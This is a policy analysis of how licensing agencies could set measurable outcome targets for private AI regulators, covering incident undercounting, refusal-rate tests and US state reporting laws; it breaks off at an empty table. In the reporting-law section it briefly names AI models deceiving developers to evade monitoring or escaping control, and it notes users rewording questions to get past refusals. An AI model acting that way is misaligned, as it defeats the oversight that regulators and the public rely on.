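# Setting measurable outcome targets for government-licensed private AI regulators

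## How licensed private regulators are supposed to answer for results

A regulatory market is a proposed way of governing artificial intelligence (AI) in which a government licenses private organisations to do most of the regulating. The government states the results it wants, such as fewer road accidents or less fraud. Every AI company in the regulated field must hire one of the licensed organisations and follow its rules. The organisation keeps its licence only if the companies it oversees deliver those results.

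The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic (which would itself be one of the regulated companies). They released a first version in December 2019, when Clark was at OpenAI. That version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), sets out the parties and their powers and works through the example of commercial drones. The journal version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), keeps the proposed system almost unchanged and reuses many of the same sentences, but it is more precise about what a government should specify. It also adds newer cases, including tests of whether advanced models could help someone build a biological weapon.

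US states have begun to legislate for bodies of roughly this kind. In 2026 California adopted a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Connecticut lets its consumer protection department approve up to five entities for a pilot program (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

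Hadfield and Clark propose private regulators to address two shortages, which they call the technical deficit and the democratic deficit. A legislature can demand that an AI system be "fair", but it cannot easily say how to measure that, since fairness has many statistical definitions and no system can satisfy all of them. Industry standards bodies have the engineers, but nobody elected them, and they too tend to leave such goals without a measurable definition. The international standard for managing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a business to adopt objectives such as fairness and then document its progress towards whatever it has adopted. In a regulatory market, elected governments choose the goal, and specialist firms with money to invest work out how to reach it.

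### Who pays, who reports and who can punish

Hadfield and Clark call the regulated companies "targets". "Client" is less confusing, because "targets" can also mean the outcomes the government requires of the private regulators.

The client pays the private regulator under a contract that the law obliges the client to sign. The scheme depends on that obligation, and *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of such markets, assumes a government strong enough to enforce it. The private regulator may be a business or a nonprofit. Its power over the client comes partly from the contract and partly from the government, which authorises it to collect fines and impose requirements. In the earlier paper, Clark and Hadfield also wanted it to have the power to order audits and revoke a client's permission to operate.

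Information, like money, flows from the client to the private regulator. In the paper's example, a private regulator of self-driving cars might demand the data that the vehicles record and use its own software to look for driving behaviour that raises the risk of a crash. It could then require the client to assess the problem, or even change the client's algorithms itself. The government's licensing agency oversees the private regulator, and can demand reports from it and suspend its licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

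Clients can also put pressure on a regulator by taking their fees to another licensed one. Hadfield and Clark want switching to be easy, because the threat of losing clients pushes regulators to find cheaper and better methods. But this also means that a regulator's income depends on the firms it oversees.

The arrangement differs in one respect from older "performance-based" regulation, where the government sets a result and each company decides how to achieve it. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) explains that the government's outcomes are criteria for licensing the private regulator, not compliance standards for its clients. The regulator translates those outcomes into technical and organisational rules for its clients, and a client in good standing with a licensed regulator is in good standing with the government. So if clients' cars crash too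 often, the regulator's licence is at risk first. The agency also has to decide whether a threshold applies to the clients as a group or to each one, because an average over ten clients could look acceptable while one of them has a very bad record.

### Metrics and principles

Hadfield and Clark use "outcome" to mean a metric or a principle that public officials set through their ordinary procedures. A metric is a quantity, and a target adds a threshold to it. Their examples of metrics include how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions and how often illegal content appears online. A principle states the result in words, so someone must judge whether a regulator has achieved it. Examples include a "reasonably low incidence of accidents" in autonomous vehicles and a ban on hiring practices that disadvantage protected groups without justification.

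For self-driving vehicles, a government could set thresholds for accident rates or traffic congestion, and add the principle that the public should remain confident in road safety. For banking, it could set a threshold for consumers' access to credit, and add principles such as the traceability of transactions and continued confidence in the stability of financial markets.

These examples differ in kind. Access to credit is a benefit, so a banking regulator could fail by being too strict as well as too lax. So could a road regulator whose cars are so cautious that they block traffic. Public confidence is an opinion, and a single widely reported crash could damage it regardless of the accident rate. Traceability is arguably a feature of how the bank keeps its records rather than a result.

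A metric and a principle can cover the same outcome. An accident-rate threshold and a principle that accidents be "reasonably low" both concern accidents. Officials set the threshold in advance, so a private regulator can know whether it is meeting it. They apply the principle case by case, which suits a field where nobody yet knows the right number, but gives the private regulator less warning and makes it harder for the agency to defend revoking a license. Hadfield and Clark expect some principles to become metrics as agencies gain experience.

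Hadfield gives more concrete examples of metrics. The government could require autonomous vehicles to crash less often than human drivers now do, and a chatbot's probability of stating falsehoods to stay below a set level. For bias, it could choose one of the many incompatible statistical measures and set a ceiling for it. Choosing that measure is a political decision, and the scheme is meant to repair the democratic deficit by having the government make it in public.

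### Why the licence has to hold quality fixed

In Hadfield and Clark's account, clients compare private regulators on cost and efficiency. Regulators "do not compete" on quality, meaning the extent to which they achieve public goals, because only those that achieve the government's outcomes are licensed to operate.

A private regulator's clients buy oversight because the law requires them to. Strict oversight costs them money in delayed launches, extra tests and fines, while much of the benefit goes to other people, such as pedestrians or bank customers. Buyers in most markets go elsewhere when they notice poor quality, but these clients may well prefer lax oversight. The design therefore depends on licensing to enforce the standards that the people at risk would demand if they were the buyers.

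A private regulator might charge a third less than its rivals because it has built software that finds dangerous behaviour faster than human inspectors can, which is the kind of invention Hadfield and Clark want the market to reward. Another might charge the same low price because it inspects less thoroughly. The licensing agency can tell the two apart only by their results. If it cannot see those results, the lax firm wins business on price just as the inventive one does, and quality drops without anyone noticing.

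A standard deterrence calculation (not Hadfield and Clark's own) shows why the threat of losing a licence depends on the agency being able to see results. Let G be what a regulator gains by going easy on its clients, in saved costs and extra business, L the value of its licence, and p the chance that the agency notices and revokes the licence. Going easy is profitable whenever G is larger than p × L. If the licence is worth $50 million and laxity brings in $5 million, the threat works only when p is above 10%. If the agency can't see results, p is close to zero, and even a very valuable licence deters very little.

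Hadfield answers the worry about lax regulators by pointing out that they lose their entire market share once the government determines that they have failed or taken bribes. She thinks private regulators are probably no easier for industry to capture than public ones, and perhaps harder. That may be right, but the argument assumes that the government can tell when a regulator has failed or taken bribes. Hadfield accepts this, writing that the model's integrity "rests entirely" on the government's capacity to regulate the regulators.

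A licence sets a minimum standard, so it gives no extra reward to a private regulator that makes its clients twice as safe as the threshold requires. That regulator may lose clients if the improvement raises their costs. So if the threshold is too low, safety is likely to stay too low until the government raises the threshold.

Clark and Hadfield treat the credit rating agencies as a warning. From 1973 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied financial firms' capital requirements to ratings from a small group of approved agencies. In the same decade the agencies stopped charging the investors who relied on ratings and began charging the issuers who needed good ones. The SEC did not supervise the approved agencies directly, and it shielded them from lawsuits over ratings that proved wrong. A 2006 law gave the SEC more power but forbade it to regulate the substance of ratings or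 the methods behind them. In 2008 whole classes of mortgage-backed securities fell from the top grade to junk almost overnight. Clark and Hadfield conclude that without strong oversight private regulators may "compete" only by lowering their standards. They cite research by Baghai and Becker, who found that Standard & Poor's won back business after embarrassing errors by issuing higher ratings than its rivals.

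Credit rating agencies are a close parallel on accountability for results. Bond issuers paid for the ratings, the state made buying them almost compulsory, and no public body was responsible for checking the ratings against how the bonds performed.

Hadfield and Clark's more hopeful precedents don't show whether numerical outcome targets work. They test other parts of the design, and none of the three, as they describe them, judges the private body by such a target. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, manufacturers pay one of several competing auditors, whose report five countries accept, and officials sit in on some audits to check the auditor. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, which shows that firms will buy such a service. But the standards can be highly prescriptive and need not concern outcomes. Since 2007, a public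 board in England and Wales has approved the bodies that regulate lawyers, guided by a list of statutory objectives, which are principles in Hadfield and Clark's sense. Hadfield adds FINRA, the private body that regulates US securities brokers under the SEC, but it has a monopoly, and she notes that the SEC's oversight of it is not outcome-based.

### What the licensing agency has to do

Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that licensed private regulation differs from industry self-regulation because the government can grant and withdraw licences. Using that power takes four kinds of work.

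The agency first has to evaluate a private regulator when it applies for a licence. A new regulator has no clients and therefore no results, so officials must judge whether its system could meet the target. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition using three techniques: checking that training data represent the population, running statistical tests on the system's output, and putting cases before panels of people, like juries. One of their imaginary countries refuses a licence to the regulator that uses panels because it lacks confidence in the qualitative approach. The country is judging the regulator's method, and it is hard to see what else it could judge before there are results.

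Hadfield and Clark would have governments monitor private regulators after licensing them. For self-driving cars, governments would track accident and congestion rates. For banks, officials could audit random samples of transactions from one regulator's clients and see how much money laundering they find. For drones, they could attack the algorithms and data to see whether a regulator's safeguards hold. Unlike counts of reported incidents, random audits and mock attacks don't depend on what a client or its regulator chose to record. Rival regulators may also help, since each has a commercial reason to expose a competitor that cheats.

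Then the agency has to attribute results to a regulator. Hadfield and Clark write of assessing a particular regulator's contribution to "excessive" accidents. To judge what is excessive, the agency would need to know how many accidents the same clients would have had under a different regulator, which nobody observes. Clients also choose their regulators, so a regulator may have a bad record because it attracted the riskiest companies.

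Finally, the threat of revocation has to be credible. The rating agencies had become so embedded in financial rules that revoking one's recognition was barely thinkable. The proposed remedy is to license several regulators in each field, so that clients of a failed one can move to another, with limits on market share if necessary and rules that let clients take their data with them. Hadfield and Clark imagine an agency overseeing five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. They concede that this wouldn't work where only two or three companies build a given type of AI. Even in larger markets, each extra regulator makes revocation easier but leaves every regulator with fewer clients, and so less evidence to judge it by.

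All of this takes money, expertise and political will, which Clark and Hadfield acknowledge their model does not supply. They cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which had delegated much of its safety certification to manufacturers' own staff before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. They report that one FAA inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work, reviewed only nine of them in fiscal year 2014. Boeing was in effect overseeing itself, which a regulatory market would forbid, but an agency that thinly staffed could not have judged an independent regulator either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving the task of oversight to a dedicated nonprofit, an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation. Participants in an April 2024 workshop of 33 experts, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory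 framework help govern AI?*, concluded that governments still needed clear goals for safe AI and stronger technical expertise, and that licensing systems needed further development.

### Harms that happen often and harms that may never have happened

Hadfield's case rests on the claim that a government can evaluate performance even when it doesn't know which technology or process produces it. This is persuasive for car crashes. They happen regularly and leave damaged vehicles and insurance claims, so an official who doesn't understand the software can still divide the number of crashes by the miles driven and compare the result with human drivers.

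Her other leading example is the outcome that an AI model should not raise the risk of a terrorist group or other non-state actor developing a biological weapon above the risk from existing methods and tools. The government cannot measure this risk by counting attacks. A year would very probably pass without one even under a careless regulator, so a year without an attack is weak evidence that a regulator is careful, and waiting for an attack is not an acceptable way to find out. For this case Hadfield and Clark propose a panel of experts, who would judge how far a regulator's tests justify confidence in the model.

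## What a target can measure: harms, incidents, test results or methods

That panel of experts would read test reports, whereas an agency overseeing driverless cars would count crashes. Hadfield and Clark accept both as ways of judging a private regulator. Crashes are events that happened to people, but officials reading test reports have to infer from a model's behavior under test what might happen elsewhere.

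### The parts of a target

Officials have to settle eight things before a licensing agency can revoke a regulator's licence for missing an aim such as "fewer crashes". The table gives an example for driverless cars, with invented numbers.

| Part | What it settles | A target for driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What the agency counts | Crashes that injure anyone, whoever was at fault |
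| Population | Whose activity counts | All the driverless cars that the regulator's clients operate, taken together |
| Exposure | What the agency divides the count by | Miles on public roads with no human driver |
| Threshold | The limit | 1.5 injury crashes per million miles |
| Period | How long the agency counts for | Two years |
| Decision rule | How the agency allows for luck | Over 50 million miles, the regulator fails if there are more than 90 crashes |
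| Attribution | Which regulator answers for a crash | The one overseeing the operator that day, or the previous one if the operator switched in the last six months |
| Consequence | What follows a failure | Conditions on the licence; after a second failure in a row, revocation |

Whether a regulator passes depends on the decision rule as well as the threshold. At 1.5 crashes per million miles, 50 million miles produce 75 crashes on average, but the actual number will vary by chance. If crashes follow the usual (Poisson) pattern for independent chance events, a regulator exactly at the limit would see more than 90 only about one time in 25. The rule in the table therefore gives the regulator the benefit of the doubt. An agency that wanted the regulator to prove itself safe would set the cut-off at 60, since a regulator at the limit would see 60 or fewer about as rarely. A regulator with 61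 to 90 crashes passes under the first rule and fails under the second, although the threshold is the same. The US National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) includes who bears the burden of proof among its questions for anyone writing a rule of this kind.

The attribution row is crude. It names a regulator to answer for each crash, but doesn't establish that better oversight would have prevented it.

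### The same parts for a biological weapon

Officials could fill in some parts of a target for the biological-weapons outcome, which requires that an AI model not add to the existing risk. The population is the models that the regulator's clients have built, and the period could again be two years. Officials could also make revocation the consequence, though this would be minor compared with the attack that triggered it.

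The other five parts are the problem. The quantity is the difference between two probabilities, one with the model and one without it, and nobody observes either. To measure exposure, a company can count conversations, but nearly all of them are harmless. The agency would need the number of serious attempts to build a weapon, and the people making those attempts hide them. The threshold could be "no increase", but the agency has no measurement to compare with it. No decision rule helps either, because a period without an attack is very weak evidence that the regulator is careful. Even if an attack does happen, the agency can't attribute it to one model without knowing how far the attacker would have got without that model, and the attacker might have used two companies' models, some published papers and a friend with laboratory training.

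The expert panel gets round this problem by having the agency judge test results instead. The agency can then set the number of tests, the pass mark and the deadline. That target is usable, but it measures performance in tests, and the experts have to judge how that performance relates to actual attacks.

### From harm to practice

An agency could measure several things between the extremes of a death and a safety manual. The most relevant is harm itself, such as people injured, money stolen or applicants wrongly refused a job. Harm is often also the hardest to measure, because serious harm may be rare or take years to appear, it usually has several causes, and many victims never report it.

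An incident is an event that can cause harm, such as a car crash, whether or not it hurt anyone. Incidents are much more common than harms, so counting them reveals a bad record sooner. But the count ignores severity. A scraped bumper counts the same as a death, so a regulator could lower its total by preventing scrapes.

Precursor events come earlier in the path to an accident, such as a car braking hard a metre from a pedestrian, or a user getting past a chatbot's safeguards and obtaining one step of a dangerous procedure. They can occur even where the disaster never has, but they are relevant only if the agency is right about what leads to it.

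The agency can use tests and audits without waiting for harm or an incident. It can order a test before a product goes on sale, give every client the same test and repeat it if the result looks odd. For instance, it could send a dummy child out in front of each company's car on a test track. The result shows only how each car behaved in the chosen cases, so the agency has to assume that real streets resemble them.

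Practices are the easiest to check. An inspector can find out in a day whether a client has a written safety plan, tests each model before release and employs qualified people. But that doesn't show whether these practices reduce harm, and a client may be following them only on paper. According to the National Academies, some people in the offshore oil industry use the term "pencil-whipping" for thick records of a safety system that have little to do with what workers do.

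It seems sensible for an agency to measure as close to the harm as it reliably can. The US limit on mercury from power plants does this, because instruments can measure mercury in the flue gas and scientists understand how it damages health. Britain's requirement that offshore lifeboats have places for 150% of the workers is just as measurable, but it has little to do with preventing the explosion that would send workers to the boats. The National Academies warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a regulator picks a measure because it is easy to take.

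A target based on actual harm can still mislead if it measures the wrong harm. Offshore regulators can reduce everyday injuries to drilling crews with little visible effect on the risk of a platform exploding. Similarly, a private regulator whose clients' chatbots rarely state falsehoods may still be bad at preventing those chatbots from giving weapons advice.

### Rules about technology, performance and management

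Legal scholars have long sorted regulation in similar ways. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. A technology-based rule, often called "prescriptive", applies when the firm acts, and specifies the equipment or steps it must use. A performance-based rule applies to the firm's output, including side effects such as pollution, and lets the firm choose its method. A management-based rule applies when the firm plans. It requires the firm to study its hazards and write a plan for controlling them, and usually to follow that plan, though a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required only the planning.

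Food safety is one of their examples of management-based regulation. US meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry processors to analyse the hazards at every stage of production and find the points where they could control contamination. Processors had to choose their own limit for each point and decide what to do if they exceeded it.

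For Coglianese and Lazer, the choice among the three depends on how much it costs the government to measure output, how similar the firms are and how stable their technology is. If the government can cheaply measure the output, or something closely correlated with it, a performance rule is workable, and generally costs less than prescribing technology because firms can look for the cheapest method. If firms are alike and their technology changes slowly, the government can find a method that suits them all and prescribe it. The case for management-based rules is strongest where output is hard to measure and firms differ, since the firms know more about their own risks than officials do. Even then, the government has to ensure that firms take the public's goals seriously in their plans and carry the plans out.

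Driverless cars qualify for a performance rule, at least for crashes, but AI-assisted bioweapons do not. For bioweapons, the government can't measure the outcome, and the technology changes too fast for officials to prescribe a method, so Coglianese and Lazer's conditions point to management-based rules. This fits poorly with a regulatory market, where the government is supposed to set the outcome and leave the methods to others. A private regulator may use all three kinds of rule on its clients. But if the government cannot measure the regulator's results, it has to judge the regulator's plans and procedures instead, and recent US bills have been moving toward this approach.

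A performance rule can also leave companies with only one way to comply. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut one of its limits on engine emissions by nearly 90% in 2007, most manufacturers had to fit catalytic converters because nothing else then available would meet the limit. Similarly, if a licensing agency set a threshold that only one testing technique could meet, private regulators would all have to use that technique. This would end the competition over methods that the market exists to encourage.

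### Means, ends and rare disasters

The National Academies' committee found that people used "performance-based" to mean two different things. Some meant rules that specify a result to achieve. Others, including the US pipeline regulator that paid for the study, meant rules that require a safety management system. Those rules are flexible but need not specify any result. The committee therefore dropped the label and asked whether each rule commands a means or an end, and whether it addresses one contributor to the problem (micro) or the whole problem (macro). The examples below come from the chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*.

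| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Install a particular type of valve | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level |
| **Macro** | Establish and carry out a safety management programme | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

The crash target belongs in the bottom right, with accident liability and general duties of care. The committee worries that firms under such rules may believe the accident won't happen to them, and that bankruptcy limits what they can lose. Both worries apply here too. A private regulator can lose at most its licence and its capital, so even a penalty it was sure to face would be tiny next to the damage from an engineered pandemic.

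The committee doubts that a regulator can show results at all for rare disasters. Officials may conclude that their rules work after a long quiet period, or that the rules have failed after a single catastrophe, and either conclusion may be wrong. Many observers thought US offshore regulation was working well until April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded and 11 workers died. A few weeks earlier, President Obama had said that new technology had made offshore drilling significantly safer. The committee thinks data on near misses could help regulators monitor their own work, but the link between near misses and major accidents might be too weak to support enforceable limits.

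The report did not conclude that management rules are better. Their effect on rare accidents is at least as hard to demonstrate, and the closing *Summary Assessment* describes claims about every type of rule as "too often anecdotal". Management rules also demand more of the government. The British and Norwegian offshore regulators have relatively large expert staffs for fewer than 500 installations, and they examine each operator's safety plans in detail. The US agency has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and has traditionally relied on checklists. Officials who judge a private regulator's plans instead of its results would need much of the expertise that a regulatory market was meant to let them do without.

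### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced prescriptive building rules with a performance code that took effect on 1 January 1993. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the purpose was to encourage innovation and efficiency. The Act also let private companies certify buildings, while local authorities remained responsible for implementing the code.

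From the mid-1990s, builders in New Zealand put up houses that let in water and rotted. In May 2003, Good Returns' *Govt announces building law changes* (2003) still referred to "hundreds of homes", discovered the year before. A later government report, described in the British trade magazine Building, put the number built between 1992 and 2002 at 89,000, a quarter of all new homes. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the financial liability. The economist Brian Easton's *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* treats that as the lowest figure. Its highest, NZ$33 billion, assumes 110,000 dwellings at an average cost of NZ$300,000 each. The two figures equal 6% and 18% of a year's GDP.

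Accounts of the cause differ. The National Academies, citing a 2003 article by Peter May, say that enforcement failed because the standards were so vague that officials could hardly ensure performance. Two parliamentary inquiries and an independent review blamed inadequate inspection, poor building work, and flawed or misused materials. A government case study, MBIE's *Weathertight homes*, describes a "perfect storm" in which the move to performance-based rules was one factor among several. The official investigator, Don Hunn, thought the Act reflected the laissez-faire philosophy of its time, according to excerpts edited by the journalist Andrew Laxon. So the case doesn't prove that performance rules fail in general, and it doesn't isolate the effect of private certifiers, since public bodies were applying the same code.

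An outcome target can mislead when the outcome takes years to appear. "The house stays dry" is easy to state as a target and eventually easy to check, but an inspector signing off a new house in 1996 could not see whether its walls would stay dry for ten years, because rot takes time to show. If certifiers had faced a two-year target like the one for cars, the agency would probably have renewed the licences of companies that had approved houses that were already rotting. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* points to weak feedback to the people applying the code, and to the failure of insurance and the courts to identify and price the main causes of leaks.

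### China's refusal test

A target based on test results can be precise. China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its assessment method uses two banks of at least 500 questions each. A model should refuse the questions in the first bank and answer those in the second, which cover subjects such as Chinese history, customs and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank and check the model's responses by hand. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

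These refusal figures appear in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text says only that a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal or "unhealthy" content, and answer the rest. For a separate test, though, it requires at least 90% of sampled responses to be free of 31 listed risks. A standards seller's catalogue still listed *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) as valid in March 2026. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published an English translation that May, questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions when Chinese AI companies are competing so hard.

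A pass is evidence of how the model answers questions like those in the bank. Luck has some effect even on that. With 300 questions, a model that would answer 7% of the forbidden ones in the long run would still pass about one time in ten. The choice of questions matters more. The refusal bank has to cover only 17 types of risk, eight under the heading of "socialist core values" and nine kinds of discrimination. Every question counts equally, so a slur about someone's home region counts as much as promotion of terrorism. Biological weapons are not named among the standard's 31 risks. TC260's earlier *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) required companies to watch for that danger but set no number for it.

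Real users can also reword a forbidden question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, a user who made 14 attempts would succeed more often than not. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and a model may refuse some questions however the user words them. Still, a 95% refusal rate on single questions doesn't show that the model would stop 95% of determined people.

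An AI model's answer to a dangerous question leads to harm only if the information is correct, the user doesn't already have it, and the user acts on it. A model with a high refusal rate may prevent no harm if a search engine supplies the same text, and could still contribute to a disaster by answering the wrong person once. To estimate harm from a refusal rate, an agency would need to know who asks such questions, how often, and what they do afterward.

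## Counting harm when reporting, detection and use all vary

An agency that counts real incidents doesn't have to guess how a test result relates to harm. But it can count only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so the number in its records is the product of four others:

recorded incidents = true rate × exposure × detection rate × reporting rate

The true rate is the number of harmful incidents per unit of activity, such as injury crashes per million miles. The target exists to bring this down, through the private regulator's rules and the client's engineering. Exposure is the amount of activity, which depends on how many people use the client's product and how much they use it. The detection rate is the share of real incidents that the client or its regulator finds. It depends on how visible the harm is and how much they spend on looking for it. The reporting rate is the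 share of detected incidents that reach the agency. An employee may not tell a manager, the client may not tell its regulator, and the regulator may not tell the agency. (The formula ignores false and duplicate reports, which push the count the other way.)

If the agency knows the exposure, it can divide the number of reported harms by it. The result is the true rate of harm multiplied by the detection and reporting rates. A private regulator influences all three, and the agency cannot separate them using the count alone.

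### A better regulator with a worse record

Suppose that the clients of two regulators each hold a million conversations with the public.

| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 1,000 | 500 |
| Detection rate | 25% | 75% |
| Reporting rate | 80% | 80% |
| Share recorded | 20% | 60% |
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 300 |

B's clients cause half as much harm as A's, but B's record looks 50% worse. If the agency set its limit at 250, B would lose its licence and A would keep it. B could look better than A only by recording fewer than 40% of its clients' incidents.

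The same thing can happen to one regulator over time. Suppose A doubles its detection rate to 50% and uses what it learns to cut true incidents from 1,000 to 700. Its recorded count rises from 200 to 280, so it would have had a lower count if it had left its monitoring alone. This happens without anyone lying or hiding anything, though a count target also gives regulators a reason to do both.

### How many workplace injuries go missing

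American statistics on workplace injuries show how large these gaps can be. Every year the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks a sample of employers about injuries and illnesses at work. State workers' compensation systems, which pay injured workers, keep separate records. Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, matched the two sets of records case by case in six states for 1998 to 2001. They used the overlap to estimate how many injuries both had missed, a method called capture–recapture that biologists developed to count wild animals.

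In Washington State, 104,664 injuries appeared in both the compensation records and the BLS survey, 95,590 only in the compensation records and 5,648 only in the survey. The compensation records therefore included about 95% of the injuries in the survey. If the two sources are independent, the records also included about 95% of the injuries the survey missed. The total would then be about 211,000 injuries, including about 5,200 in neither source, and the survey would have caught only 52% of the total.

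After adjusting for differences between employers, workers and types of injury, Boden and Ozonoff estimated that the survey caught between 51% and 76% of injuries, depending on the state, and that the compensation systems caught between 65% and 93%. Both ranges are probably too high, because the sources are not fully independent. Sometimes the same person at a company fills in both forms, and an injury that a worker never mentions will rarely reach either. If appearing in one source multiplied an injury's odds of appearing in the other by five, the survey's range would drop to between 37% and 71%.

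For a licensing agency, variation in undercounting is a bigger problem than undercounting itself. If every regulator recorded half of its clients' incidents, the agency could still rank them correctly. But the BLS survey recorded an estimated 55% of injuries in Washington and 76% in West Virginia, under the same national rules. If the two states had identical injury rates, West Virginia's would have appeared 38% higher. Coverage was even lower in Michigan. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed By the Current National Surveillance System?*, Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006) calculated that the survey missed 61% of cases there, or up to 68% after allowing for cases in neither source.

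Much of the undercount seems to come from confusion. *An update on SOII undercount research activities* (Gunter, 2016) describes interviews with 103 Washington workplaces about 171 compensation claims missing from the survey. Errors in the employer's injury log explained 45% of them, and mistakes in filling in the survey another 15%. About a third arose because the two systems have different rules or because researchers could not link the records. In a wider set of interviews, employers counted missed shifts instead of calendar days, or left temporary workers off the log. These are employers' own explanations, so they may understate concealment. Gunter, who works at the BLS, reports that the agency's research confirmed an undercount but did not establish its size.

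Incentives also affect which injuries get reported. Boden and Ozonoff point out that an injured worker who doesn't file a compensation claim loses money, but loses nothing if the employer leaves the injury off its log. The employer may also worry that a high injury rate will bring an inspector. Some workers don't tell their employer about their injuries at all, and *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found 20 studies of this among American workers.

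### Reports without punishment

Aviation authorities get more reports by promising not to punish the people who make them. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report mistakes and unsafe conditions, and it removes their names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration had first tried to run the system itself, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could ground them. The FAA generally waives the fine or suspension for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

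A rise in reports may therefore mean only that more people trust the system, and NASA warns against using the numbers to judge how common a problem is. A licensing agency could also keep reports confidential, but it would have trouble ensuring that they go unpunished. If a regulator loses its licence at the ninety-first report, it has a reason to discourage reports even when no individual employee has anything to fear. The agency would have to exclude reports made for learning from the count that decides the licence.

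### What AI companies must report

Three US states have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents". They are California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), or SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three use nearly the same four definitions:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
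- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. The laws define this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and in which the model helped create a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaped control.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

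Only the last of these can happen before anyone suffers harm. A developer whose weights are stolen may have nothing to report until someone is hurt as a result. Even if they report honestly, most developers will probably have few or no incidents to report in most years, which is too few to compare private regulators. The deception category also depends heavily on detection, because a developer won't report a deception it hasn't noticed.

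California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours. In the text published by the New York State Senate, that period starts when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief. Counting from reasonable belief is better than California's rule because a developer can't gain time by leaving an investigation unfinished. Illinois's governor signed its law in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law and New York's amendments both take effect on 1 January 2027.

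California can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to report, but only if the developer's corporate group had revenue above $500 million the previous year. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report but don't face that fine. New York's penalties start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

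California keeps incident reports out of public records and will issue only anonymised totals, so outsiders won't be able to calculate any company's incident rate. Officials with access to the reports would struggle too, because SB 53 does not require the state's form to ask how much people used the model. The form must ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model.

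The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The law firm A&O Shearman gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of such a breach. Such incidents could be common enough to count, but many would go undetected because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the system treated anyone else. The European Commission expected the duty to apply from August 2026 when it published its draft guidance, *AI Act* (2025), but an amendment has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

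Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason not to report, but it offers much less protection than the aviation waiver.

Public databases can't fill the gap. The EU wants its reporting to align with the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers its cases from news articles. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts submissions from anyone but also relies largely on press reports. Both help show what kinds of thing go wrong, but their totals depend on what journalists choose to cover. A famous company's chatbot will therefore appear more often than an obscure firm's hiring software, even if the software harms more people.

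### Dividing by the right amount of use

Even a perfect count of AI incidents would need to be divided by a measure of use, and the choice of measure can reverse a comparison between regulators. Suppose one regulator oversees chatbots and another oversees AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Each regulator's clients have 100 incidents in a month. The usage figures below are invented.

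| Measure of exposure | Chatbots | Agents | Incidents per unit, chatbots | Incidents per unit, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
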